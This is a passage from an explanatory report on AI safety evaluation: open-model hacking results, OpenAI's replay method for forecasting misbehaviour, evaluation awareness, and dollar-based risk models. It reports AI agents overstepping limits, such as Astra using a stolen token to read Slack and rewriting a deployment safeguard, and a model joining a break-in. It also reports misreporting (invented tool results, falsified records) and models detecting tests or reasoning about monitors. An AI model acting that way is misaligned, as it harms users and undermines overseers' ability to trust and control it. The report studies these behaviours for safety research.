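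| Range | Conditions | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Small company network with antivirus on every machine; the model starts inside | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced | The model starts outside, with no login details | 1 of 10 | None |
| Zero Energy | Well-secured network with no planted route | None of 12 | None of 12 |

These numbers are too small to show that the models are equally good. On Doing Life, K3.1 Pro completed an average of 20 of the 23 steps and Mythos 5 completed 19, which is better evidence that they are close. None of the ranges had active defenders, and AISI did not test other skills such as exploit development.

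AISI had disabled the safeguards on Mythos 5 but tested K3.1 Pro as Moonshot released it, and K3.1 Pro refused nothing. The tested configuration was therefore essentially the deployed one, and the test differed from a real attack mainly in its target.

Faisal puts the cost of a successful K3.1 Pro run at about $42. If failed runs cost the same, ten attempts at Doing Life would cost $420, or $140 for each of the three successes.

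### Using closed models to forecast open ones

Tests of closed models without safeguards can forecast what people will later be able to do with open models. If open models reach the same ability a few months later, the closed model's score is an early estimate of what will then be available with no effective safeguards. AISI's comparisons give the following delays for hacking:

| Open model | Closed model it roughly matched | Delay |
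|---|---|---|
| Models from January to September 2025 | The best closed models | 6–10 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, on separate tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2, on separate tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, on ranges | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, on new ranges | Claude Mythos 5 | About 4½ months |

In July, AISI said its estimated delay of 4 to 7 months could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring. Applying the estimate to Mythos 5 would still have given a date between October 2026 and January 2027 for an open equivalent. K3.1 Pro was released in October and its weights in November. One correct forecast is modest support for the estimate, but it came after unusually fast progress, when the delay might easily have grown.

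For GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, the same estimate implies that an open model with similar hacking ability would appear between January and April 2027. According to Faisal, AISI expects open models to match the abilities of today's best closed models during 2027. If they do, Astra's results on Zero Energy will become a much better guide to deployed risk, because users of the open models won't face OpenAI's filters or account checks.

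The forecast could be too late, because AISI made no special effort in July to get the best performance from open models and so probably underestimated them slightly. It could also be too early, because DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on cyber ranges than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models even when it was new. The delay also depends on a few companies continuing to publish their strongest models. These estimates cover only hacking, so they don't show when open models will match closed ones in biology.

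When open-weight models gain this ability, it may also cost less to use. At the developers' advertised prices in July, AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was less capable on the ranges, but an attacker can afford many more failed attempts at that price.

AISI describes the delay as time for defenders to prepare, but they have less of that time when results come out late. AISI published Astra's Zero Energy results almost three months after the model's release. If the estimate of 4 to 7 months holds, defenders who waited for those results had between one and four months left.

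## Forecasting behaviour by replaying real conversations

Hacking scores measure a model's capability, not its propensity to misbehave in ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which OpenAI published in June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often a new model would misbehave by having it continue conversations that people had held with an older one. They then checked the forecasts against real use. Hacking test results can't be checked so directly, because a result on a cyber range and a number of break-ins are different quantities.

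### How a replay works

The method has five steps:

1. Pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Count each known kind with a fixed grading procedure. The share of replies that show it is the forecast.
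5. After release, repeat the count on real conversations with the new model.

Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded both the replayed and the real replies, so the study tests whether a replay predicts how this grader will label real replies. If the grader misses some deception in both sets, a forecast can look accurate even though the true rate of deception is higher.

The study covers about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. It excludes temporary chats, business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Someone planning a crime has good reason to choose a temporary chat, so the sample may underrepresent the most serious misuse.

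Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Some are forbidden content, such as hate speech or help with violent crime, and others are misaligned actions, such as lying to the user about what a tool returned. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered the main forecasts on 20 April, after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

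### Difficult prompts and real rates

OpenAI's usual test of forbidden content consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Such prompts are good for finding weaknesses, but they are a poor guide to ordinary use, as the results for hateful content show:

| Hateful content | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of replies to difficult prompts | 15.9% | 2.1% | 5.7% |
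| Share of real replies after release | 0.038% | 0.018% | 0.039% |

The difficult prompts gave a rate about 420 times the real one for GPT-5.1 and about 120 times for GPT-5.2, so no single correction can convert the rate on difficult prompts into the real rate. On these prompts, GPT-5.4 also seemed much safer than GPT-5.1, although the two models produced hateful content about equally often in real use.

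A model with a perfect test score can still fail in deployment. GPT-5.4 never failed the difficult prompts about non-violent crime, but it gave forbidden help with such crime in about 11 of every 100,000 real replies.

Developers may care less about exact rates than about whether a problem will get better or worse. The study compares both methods on 13 cases in which the real rate of some forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replays predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 cases (92%) and difficult prompts in seven (54%).

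Three of those cases concern extremist content. Every model had a perfect score on the difficult prompts there, so the prompts showed no change in either direction, which the study counts as a miss. On the other ten cases, replays were right nine times and difficult prompts seven times. Much of the replays' advantage therefore comes from cases where the difficult prompts had become too easy to register any change. This is a real weakness of the older test, but harder prompts might remove some of that advantage.

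Replays got one large change wrong. Sexual content rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2, but both replays and difficult prompts had predicted a fall. Across all 27 cases, including small changes, replays were right in 20 and difficult prompts in 16.

The team also used each category's earlier results to convert difficult-prompt scores into predicted rates for GPT-5.4. Replays came closer to the actual rates in six of nine categories, with a one-sided p-value of 0.047. Williams and colleagues warn against treating this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the difficult-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes. In the forecasts made before the release, replays had also done better on average, but not by enough to rule out chance (p = 0.13).

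### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports 60 forecasts, covering 20 categories for each of three models. Predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a forecast of twice the true rate counts as much as a forecast of half, whether the behaviour is common or rare. The median error was a factor of 1.5. For a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, that would mean a forecast of 15 or about 7.

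The correlation is less impressive than it looks because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, and these differences mostly persist from one model to the next. Any forecast that ranks the kinds roughly correctly will therefore have a high correlation. On the published rates for GPT-5.4, the replay forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88, while using GPT-5.2's old rates as the forecast gives about 0.87.

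Williams and colleagues had preregistered a tougher test of whether replays would forecast better than assuming that incident rates stay the same. They scored each forecast by how unlikely it made the observed number of incidents. Replays scored better in 11 of 20 categories but not on average (p = 0.66).

A few categories show why the average hides so much. The rates below are per 100,000 replies:

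| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning indicated was not | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay predicted almost exactly a threefold rise in false claims about tools, which a forecast of no change would have missed. But it also predicted an increase in concealed uncertainty that did not occur, and it predicted that the model would present far fewer falsehoods as true, when the rate actually rose.

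Replays predict rates better than assuming no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. The first result makes replays look better than they are, because assuming no change is bound to be badly wrong where rates changed a lot, and nobody knows before a release which categories those will be. Replays seem most useful as a warning of a possible shift for the developer to investigate, and less useful as a replacement for last month's figures.

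Even a perfect simulation would struggle to predict exact rates, because they change while the model stays the same. In the median category, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Changes to the model's standing instructions during a deployment explain some of this variation, and users' habits may explain some. The team suspects that using only the most recent conversations would have improved its forecasts.

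### The 21-fold error

OpenAI calls the browser trick in the table's last row "calculator hacking". The model uses its web browser to do a sum but behaves as if it had searched for information. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2:

35.2 / 1.7 ≈ 21

The forecast was 17 cases per million replies, but the actual rate was 352. GPT-5.2's rate had been 110 per million, so the forecast implied that the behaviour would become about six times rarer, but it became about three times more common. Assuming no change would have given a smaller error, a factor of 3.2.

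To find the cause, the team had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own real conversations. The model and the conversations were the same as in actual use, so any remaining gap had to come from the simulation. That gap accounted for most of the largest errors. The main suspected cause is that the replays ran on different software from the live product, a difference OpenAI says it has since fixed. Differences between these conversations and those with GPT-5.2 mattered much less. The team estimates that with a perfect simulation, the worst error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold, which would have put the calculator forecast at 14 or more.

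This is encouraging, because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what users will ask next. But the 2.5 was calculated after the fact, and only later forecasts can confirm it. A developer can also run a version of this check before a release by replaying the current model's conversations. Where the replay fails to reproduce rates the developer already knows, its forecast for the next model deserves little trust.

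The calculator error doesn't explain the whole failure to beat the no-change assumption, which would still have scored slightly better without that category.

Calculator hacking is also the only evidence that replays can reveal unfamiliar problems. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated search of replayed conversations would have found it before that model's release. For GPT-5.4, the search of real traffic found no new kind of misbehaviour. The team takes this as evidence that none occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies, if its search catches anything that appears at least ten times in the sample.

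### Whether the model knows it is in a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make the model look safer or more reckless than it is in ordinary use. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that this awareness had already influenced the results of behavioural tests.

Awareness of being tested can also develop without anyone intending it. While OpenAI was training o3 to be more capable, the share of such tests in which the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training included no tests of that kind.

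Replayed conversations should contain fewer clues that the model is being tested, because real people wrote them for their own purposes. Williams and colleagues checked this by asking a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether each record came from a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as intended) and for "metagaming" (thinking about how someone will grade or monitor its work).

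| Sign of awareness | Real use | Replays | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy says it is a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–27% |
| Reasoning about grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

The ordinary tests range from coding and mathematics benchmarks to scenarios that tempt a model to deceive. The separate copy recognised nearly all of them, mostly from obvious clues such as exam-style questions. This shows that a model can recognise the tests when asked, but not that it would notice unprompted. In the coding and mathematics tests, GPT-5.2 never wrote that it was in an alignment test.

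The rates for replays were close to those for real use on all three measures, which is strong evidence that GPT-5.2 can fail to recognise a test built from ordinary chats. This was an easy case, though, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A new model continues conversations in which an older model wrote the earlier replies, and it might notice the difference in style. In a discussion of the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one commenter said that a failed tool or an unexpected change to a file can also make a model suspicious, in real use as well as in replays.

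Written reasoning doesn't reliably show what a model has noticed. In one test that tempted o3 to falsify records, OpenAI found metagaming in 55% of samples late in capability training but in only 2.7% by the time it deployed the model. Falsification fell from 95% to 0.7%. OpenAI couldn't tell whether o3 had started behaving well for good reasons or still had other reasons and had stopped writing them down.

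### Replaying coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI also used replays before releasing GPT-5.5, and its system card for GPT-5.6 has separate sections on ChatGPT and internal use. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent.

Agents are harder to replay than chats because they read files, run commands and contact other services, and those files and services may have changed since the original task. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm that the developer wants to forecast. OpenAI therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses, using a reconstructed copy of the files.

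To check how realistic the simulations were, OpenAI showed a judge model the real and simulated versions of a task and asked which was real. A judge that could not tell them apart would pick the simulated version half the time. In the June study, the judge picked it 11.6% of the time with a basic simulator and 49.5% when the simulator had access to the original record, the code and past tool responses. For Astra the figure was 42.6%, so the judge identified the real version more often than chance.

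A monitor then rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 means something that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Astra received 34 level 3 flags (0.063% of tasks) and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 (0.135%). Neither received a level 4. Astra therefore had 53% fewer level 3 flags. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval is about 30% to 69% fewer, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

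In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another case, Astra rewrote a safeguard that was blocking an unreviewed change from going live. Astra was flagged more often than GPT-5.6 Sol for searching for login details, but less often for most other kinds of behaviour.

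These rates are far lower than those from OpenAI's hardest hacking tasks, where GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets in more than half of its runs. The two tests count different behaviour, so neither figure corrects the other. The replay is the better starting point for estimating the risk from routine coding, while the hacking result is more relevant when an agent will be given an impossible task and a huge budget.

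Evaluation awareness, or recognition that a task may be a test, may also partly explain Astra's better behaviour. It appeared in Astra's reasoning in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work, which came from several models. When OpenAI compared the two models only on tasks where neither one's reasoning showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This makes evaluation awareness a less likely explanation, but the check can't exclude tasks where Astra was aware and its reasoning didn't show it.

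Astra's output mentioned being tested far more often in purpose-built tests than in the replay. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such remarks in 41% of samples at Astra's second-highest effort setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. The replay's 9.6% is a clear improvement, but well short of the near-perfect match GPT-5.2 showed in ordinary chats.

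A more serious problem is that the monitor judged misbehaviour by reading the models' reasoning, and Astra's reasoning is less revealing than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Flags could have dropped partly because misbehaviour was harder to see. This probably matters more for deception than for deleting a database, which leaves traces in the model's actions.

OpenAI presents the result as a signal about use inside the company, not as a direct measure of safety for customers. It published the forecast without a count from Astra's real use, so the claim of 53% fewer flags hasn't been checked against real use as the GPT-5.4 forecasts were.

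### What replays cannot replace

Replays are weakest on rare disasters. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, the chance that a replay of 1 million includes even one is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.095

A developer would need to replay about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in every 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the imbalance. That works only if the developer can guess which conversations are risky.

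A model with a low average rate of misbehaviour can still be involved in a serious incident. OpenAI wrote in its system card for GPT-5.6 that the model sometimes took actions users hadn't asked for, but at low rates. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Replaying ordinary coding tasks probably would not have predicted the break-in, because few of them resemble an impossible hacking exercise.

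Replaying old conversations also has trouble with determined attackers, because the conversations contain what people typed to get past an old model, and attackers change their approach when a new model refuses. The study replays one reply at a time, so it can't capture how someone adapts after each refusal. Simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in early experiments, but those experiments measured average rates, which a few skilled attackers would barely affect. For Astra, OpenAI ran separate tests in which AI attackers adapted over many turns, and it counted a defence as successful only if every attempt failed.

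People also change what they ask for when a model becomes more capable. Few users of an older model would have given it a week-long project, so its conversations are little help in predicting how a successor will behave on the fifth day of one. OpenAI had to pause internal use of one model built for long-running tasks following incidents with it, and now advises that tests match real use in length as well as kind.

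*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives some idea of how quickly conversations become outdated for forecasting. The researchers replayed about 100,000 chats from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. In the main study's version of the experiment, forecasts from these chats were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less about 64% of the time. This makes public chats a useful start for outside researchers, who can't see OpenAI's traffic.

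But the errors were much larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, such as false claims about finished work or tool results. Few people used chatbots as agents in 2023, so the old conversations contain little that would elicit such behaviour. Forecasts based on today's traffic will have the same weakness for new uses of the next model.

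## Converting test scores into estimates of harm

A hacking score, unlike a replay forecast, needs converting before anyone can compare it with real harm. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk*, argued that evaluators must also assess whether attackers will adopt a model and how much damage they could do with it. Most evaluation reports omit this step, but two papers from 2026 propose ways to do it.

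### A network of linked probabilities

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) criticize developers' capability thresholds for relying on words like "meaningful" and "significant" and for being yes-or-no cut-offs with no probabilities attached. They propose Bayesian networks to address these problems.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities. Each quantity is a node with a list of possible states and a probability for each state. An arrow from one node to another means the first affects the probabilities of the second. When new evidence changes one node, a standard calculation updates the others.

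The paper's example is phishing. Its network links strengths of the attack, such as how well a model writes, to defences such as email filtering, and ends with the chance that an employee opens a malicious email. It is only an illustration, but a much smaller version shows how the arithmetic works. In an experiment by Heiding and colleagues that the paper cites, 54% of people clicked when AI had researched them and written the message, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. Suppose a fifth of phishing messages are of the better kind. The chance of a click is then

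0.2 × 0.54 + 0.8 × 0.12 ≈ 0.20

If improved models raise that share to four-fifths, the chance rises to about 46%. The network can also be used to infer a message's quality from whether somebody clicked on it. With the original share, a message that somebody clicked on has a 53% chance of being one of the better ones.

Capability tests would provide data for the nodes for writing quality and automation. Red-team exercises would show how easily attackers get past refusals and filters, and threat reports and studies of employees would provide much of the remaining data. Experts would estimate whatever is still missing. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it were a certain number of observations, so that real data can gradually outweigh it. For example, an estimate of 30% that counts as ten observations would fall to 14% after forty real cases with four successes.

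The hardest step is converting a test score into the probabilities that a network needs, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that no standard method yet exists for this. Their proposal shows where a test result would go in the network, but not what probability to enter.

### What happened when experts supplied the numbers

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published a month earlier by the risk-management group SaferAI and others, gives numerical estimates of the risk from nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. It models each kind as a Bayesian network that starts from scores on two hacking benchmarks. For each step of the attack, experts estimate the chance of success, given those scores and success at the previous step. Multiplying these chances gives the probability that the whole attack works. The expected damage per year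 is that probability multiplied by the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year and the damage per successful attack.

The team approached 43 human experts, and nine took part. These nine gave estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against small businesses. A language model playing five experts supplied the estimates for the other eight scenarios. On the shared scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were never more than 15% away from the humans', but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound, and the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ more than tenfold.

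In two of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of late 2025 appeared to reduce risk. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers. But part of the reduction seems to come from the method. The baseline allowed for rare, very large losses, while the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges, which lowers the average even if a typical attack does the same damage. The team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

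### From a cyber range to a dollar figure

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a simpler calculation. The expected yearly harm from one kind of attack is

E[H] = N × P × h

where *N* is the number of attempts per year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* is the harm from each success.

For attacks on larger companies, *P* comes from The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range. The paper lists the average number of steps each model completed, but it sets *P* to the share of runs that completed all 32, so a model that completed 31 steps in every run would have a *P* of zero. Claude Mythos Preview finished six of ten runs, so its *P* is 0.60. The paper reports two of ten for GPT-5.5, or 0.20.

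The calculation also needs an estimate of the annual damage from cybercrime without AI. Anterola and colleagues use $500 billion, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, from *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026). They divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack, choosing values that add up to the total. They then assume that AI adds some attempts of each kind.

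For ransomware against larger companies, they start with 50,000 attempts a year and assume that AI adds 10%. Of the added attempts, 60% succeed, and each success costs $4 million:

0.10 × 50,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion

Estimated harm across all ten categories totals $67.9 billion a year for a model as capable as Mythos Preview on an open public service. Anterola and colleagues describe their inputs as illustrative.

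The $12 billion estimate changes substantially under other reasonable assumptions. A model on The Last Ones starts inside the network, so the 60% doesn't account for getting in. Elsewhere the paper puts the chance of getting in at 0.60, and including it would cut the estimate to $7.2 billion. The paper also estimates *P* by multiplying the chances of success at each phase of an attack, which gives 0.084 and lowers the estimate to $1.7 billion. Anterola and colleagues report the sevenfold difference between the two estimates of *P* as an open question.

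The figure could also be too low, because it counts only new attempts. If AI raised the success rate of the existing 50,000 attempts from the assumed 50% to 60%, the estimate would rise by $20 billion to $32 billion.

### The input that matters most

Doubling any one input doubles the result for that kind of attack, so the most important input is the one with the widest range of plausible values. The paper's own figures show how far the overall total moves:

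| Input | Range | Total harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Complete runs on The Last Ones | None to 6 of 10 | $49.9 billion to $67.9 billion |
| Share of simpler attacks that defenders' own AI offsets | 75% to none | $30.7 billion to $67.9 billion |
| Yearly cost of cybercrime without AI | $100 billion to $1 trillion | $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion |
| Who can use the model | Vetted customers only to open weights | $0.32 billion to $135.8 billion |

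Access has by far the largest effect of any input, changing the total more than 400-fold, but it has the least evidence behind it. Anterola and colleagues assume, without citing a source, that vetting customers cuts misuse by the least skilled attackers to 0.1% of its level on a public service, and misuse by the most skilled to 9%. If vetting let through a little over three times as much misuse as they assume, the total would pass $1 billion. They take this reference point from California's frontier-AI law, SB 53, but acknowledge that the law's figure applies to damage from a single incident, while their total adds up many small attacks over a year.

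The test score has little effect on the estimated harm. A model that never finished the range would still account for $49.9 billion of harm a year, about fifty times the reference point, and a model that always finished would account for $79.9 billion. Most of the harm comes from phishing, scams and common malware, which the range doesn't test. This follows from how the authors divided up the $500 billion, so it isn't evidence that range scores are unimportant. But it means the dollar estimate can't explain why finishing the range should be the point at which a model becomes dangerous.

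### A trigger for stronger safeguards

The paper proposes a floor, a common minimum for all developers, who could set stricter thresholds of their own. This floor doesn't depend on the dollar estimate. At its lowest level, a model would need stronger safeguards once its rate of complete runs on The Last Ones is distinguishable from zero. Testers would set the software, the number of runs and a budget of 100 million tokens in advance. Anterola and colleagues chose this level because no model before 2026 had finished The Last Ones. Higher levels cover finding software flaws independently and breaking into well-protected targets from start to finish.

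Crossing the floor doesn't settle whether a company should release a model, because the same model might be acceptable for internal use and unacceptable on a public service. On the paper's central estimate, keeping harm below $1 billion a year would mean cutting exposure to

1 / 67.9 ≈ 1.5%

of its level on an open public service. Anterola and colleagues offer this as a target for auditors to check, without claiming that any company meets it.

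A single success is enough to trigger the floor, even though the floor was designed to stop one lucky run from deciding the outcome. It requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, and with the exact method the paper specifies, any success meets that requirement. One success in ten runs gives a lower end of about 0.25%. A model that truly succeeds 5% of the time would have a 40% chance of triggering the floor in ten runs and a 92% chance in fifty. Erring towards caution is reasonable for a minimum trigger, but a developer that wanted to avoid triggering it would have an incentive to run few tests.

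Kimi K3's single complete run in July would probably have been enough. Its developer was about to publish the weights, so any stronger safeguards would have had to come before that release.

### Checking the estimates against real attacks

No one appears to have published a comparison of any of these models with recorded incidents. For GPT-5.5 behind ordinary safety filters, the inputs in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* imply about $33 billion of extra harm a year. That is about 7% of a $500 billion baseline that is uncertain by a factor of ten, so the increase would be too small to detect in global estimates. The FBI's count of reported losses is more concrete, but its $16.6 billion figure for 2024 covers only a small part of the estimated total.

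Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether a network would have predicted a known event, such as the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude, from earlier data. One event would be a weak test, because a 20% estimate could be right whether or not the event happened.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), written after a workshop with 22 experts, describes problems with broader comparisons. Estimates of the damage from attacks vary widely between sources, and incident records often don't show whether AI contributed. As AI becomes a routine tool, researchers will also have fewer attacks without it to compare against. Trials with recruited participants, like the biology trial, may then be the only way to measure uplift.

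Checking the inputs separately is more practical. Researchers would need counts of failed and successful attacks, broken down by type of attacker and target, and results from cyber ranges with active defenders. For the access estimates, they would need to know how often false identities pass vetting, how often jailbreaks work and how often criminals take over approved accounts. Insurance claims and ransomware payment records could help estimate the cost of each attack, and the incident reports that SB 53 and the EU's AI Act require could fill other gaps.

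The largest harms may have no comparable precedent. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page describes a July 2026 report on whether AI could enable a catastrophic attack on the US power grid. Such an attack would have to cut power to around 100 million people for roughly a week, about 10,000 times the disruption of any cyberattack on a grid so far.

Even then, a risk model can help evaluators choose what to test. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* examines malware that spreads by itself and destroys data, like WannaCry and NotPetya. It divides the risk into attackers' ability, their willingness and the resulting damage, drawing on past cases and a pilot survey of experts and forecasters. It finds that the bottleneck is a rare kind of exploit that takes control of widely used software without the victim doing anything. Testing an AI model's ability to produce such exploits would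 be more informative about worms than a general hacking score.

### Whether the numbers help

The best argument for quantifying risk is that other people can find the mistakes. Because Anterola and colleagues published every input, anyone can see that the $12 billion estimate leaves out the work of breaking in. A statement that a model gives "significant uplift" is much harder to correct. Quantifying risk also shows which measurements would be most useful. Here, better data on access would improve the estimate far more than another ten runs on the range.

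The opposing worry is that a precise figure built on guesses will look more reliable than it is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns against "premature closure around simplified risk scores". Multiplication makes the problem worse. Suppose each of four inputs could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are independent and similar in size, the corresponding range for the product is a factor of nine either way:

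3^√4 = 9

If four inputs are each wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, their product is wrong by a factor of 81. The inputs are also unlikely to be independent, since a model that makes one step of an attack easier probably helps with others. Ten inputs form 45 pairs that might be related, but according to the workshop paper, most current risk models treat all the inputs as independent.

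The SaferAI team published ranges, which helps, but they show what experts believe, and the experts could all be wrong in the same direction. Anterola and colleagues gave single values and left ranges for later work. Their conclusion that an open public service would cause more than $1 billion a year in harm holds across the whole range for the cost of cybercrime, but still depends on their untested guess about how many attacks AI adds. These risk models are already useful for comparing ways of releasing an AI model and for deciding what to measure next, but they shouldn't yet be used for decisions that would change if the estimate were ten times smaller.

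## How companies, reviewers and governments use the results

Most large developers rely on threshold policies because dollar estimates of harm are still too uncertain to base release decisions on. In such a policy, the company describes a dangerous ability in advance and states what it will do if a model has it. The company then tests each new model, compares the results with the threshold, and adds protections or holds the model back if necessary.

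### From a score to a decision

Comparing a model with a threshold usually takes more than one score. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, describes three common methods. The cheapest is to show that the new model is no more capable than one the company has already judged safe. If testers can't show this, they can look for a bottleneck, a missing skill that experts think keeps attackers from causing serious harm, and check whether the model provides it. The most expensive method is to have people act out a large part of the attack with and without the model, as Active Site did in its laboratory trial.

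If the model has the ability, some policies list the safeguards it must have, while others require another risk assessment with safeguards in place.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a High rating requires safeguards before release, and a Critical rating requires them during development too. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" and uses tests meant to give a warning before a model reaches one. Before the general release of a model that has reached one of these levels, the company must approve a written case that the model's safeguards are adequate.

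Anthropic has moved furthest from fixed rules. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised this change, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended it as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic still has thresholds, and it now also publishes a risk report every three to six months, which covers some unreleased models.

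Under all three policies, a company can release a model that crosses a threshold if it judges the safeguards good enough, as OpenAI did with Astra. Staying below a threshold doesn't guarantee release. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview even though its policy didn't require it to.

### Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite and Reflection's Beam

Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite scored 29% on the Virology Capabilities Test, on which expert virologists averaged 22%. Amazon still judged the model to be below its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses that threshold by enabling a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy such a weapon, not by reaching a particular test score.

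*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) also describes an independent uplift study with nearly 800 participants. The study put the model below the threshold overall but found that its help improved the technical parts of radiological attack plans, so Amazon strengthened its filters and monitoring for those topics.

The report's reasoning about hacking is weaker. Nova often found a flaw in a program but couldn't turn it into a working attack. Krishna and colleagues take this as a sign that its abilities "naturally align with legitimate security education". But these failures are evidence of limited skill and don't show how a more skilled model would behave.

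Reflection, which released its first open-weight model in November 2026, sets its risk threshold relative to other open models. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates Beam "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control, meaning that the model doesn't materially add to the threats from comparable open models. On a molecular biology test, Beam scored 48.5%, well above the 33% reference score for human experts, but seven of the 12 other models scored higher. An absolute threshold would give more weight to the comparison with experts.

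Reflection tested Beam's hacking ability with 50 challenges from Irregular. Beam solved nine of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the medium ones, but failed the only expert challenge. Reflection concluded that the model's ability was "competent but clearly bounded".

The details make that conclusion less convincing. Most of the models solved all or nearly all of the easy challenges. Beam did worse on those but solved the second-highest number of hard ones, so its scores probably understate its ability. Reflection used general software that it hadn't tuned for hacking, and it acknowledges that better software could raise the score materially. It argues that the drop from medium to hard challenges is too large for this to change the rating, but Beam's users have the weights and can tune the software themselves.

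### The inability argument, premise by premise

In 2024, developers mostly relied on inability arguments, often without spelling them out. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote one out for hacking. The authors came from GovAI and AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The template's argument comes down to six premises:

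| Premise | Evidence for it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
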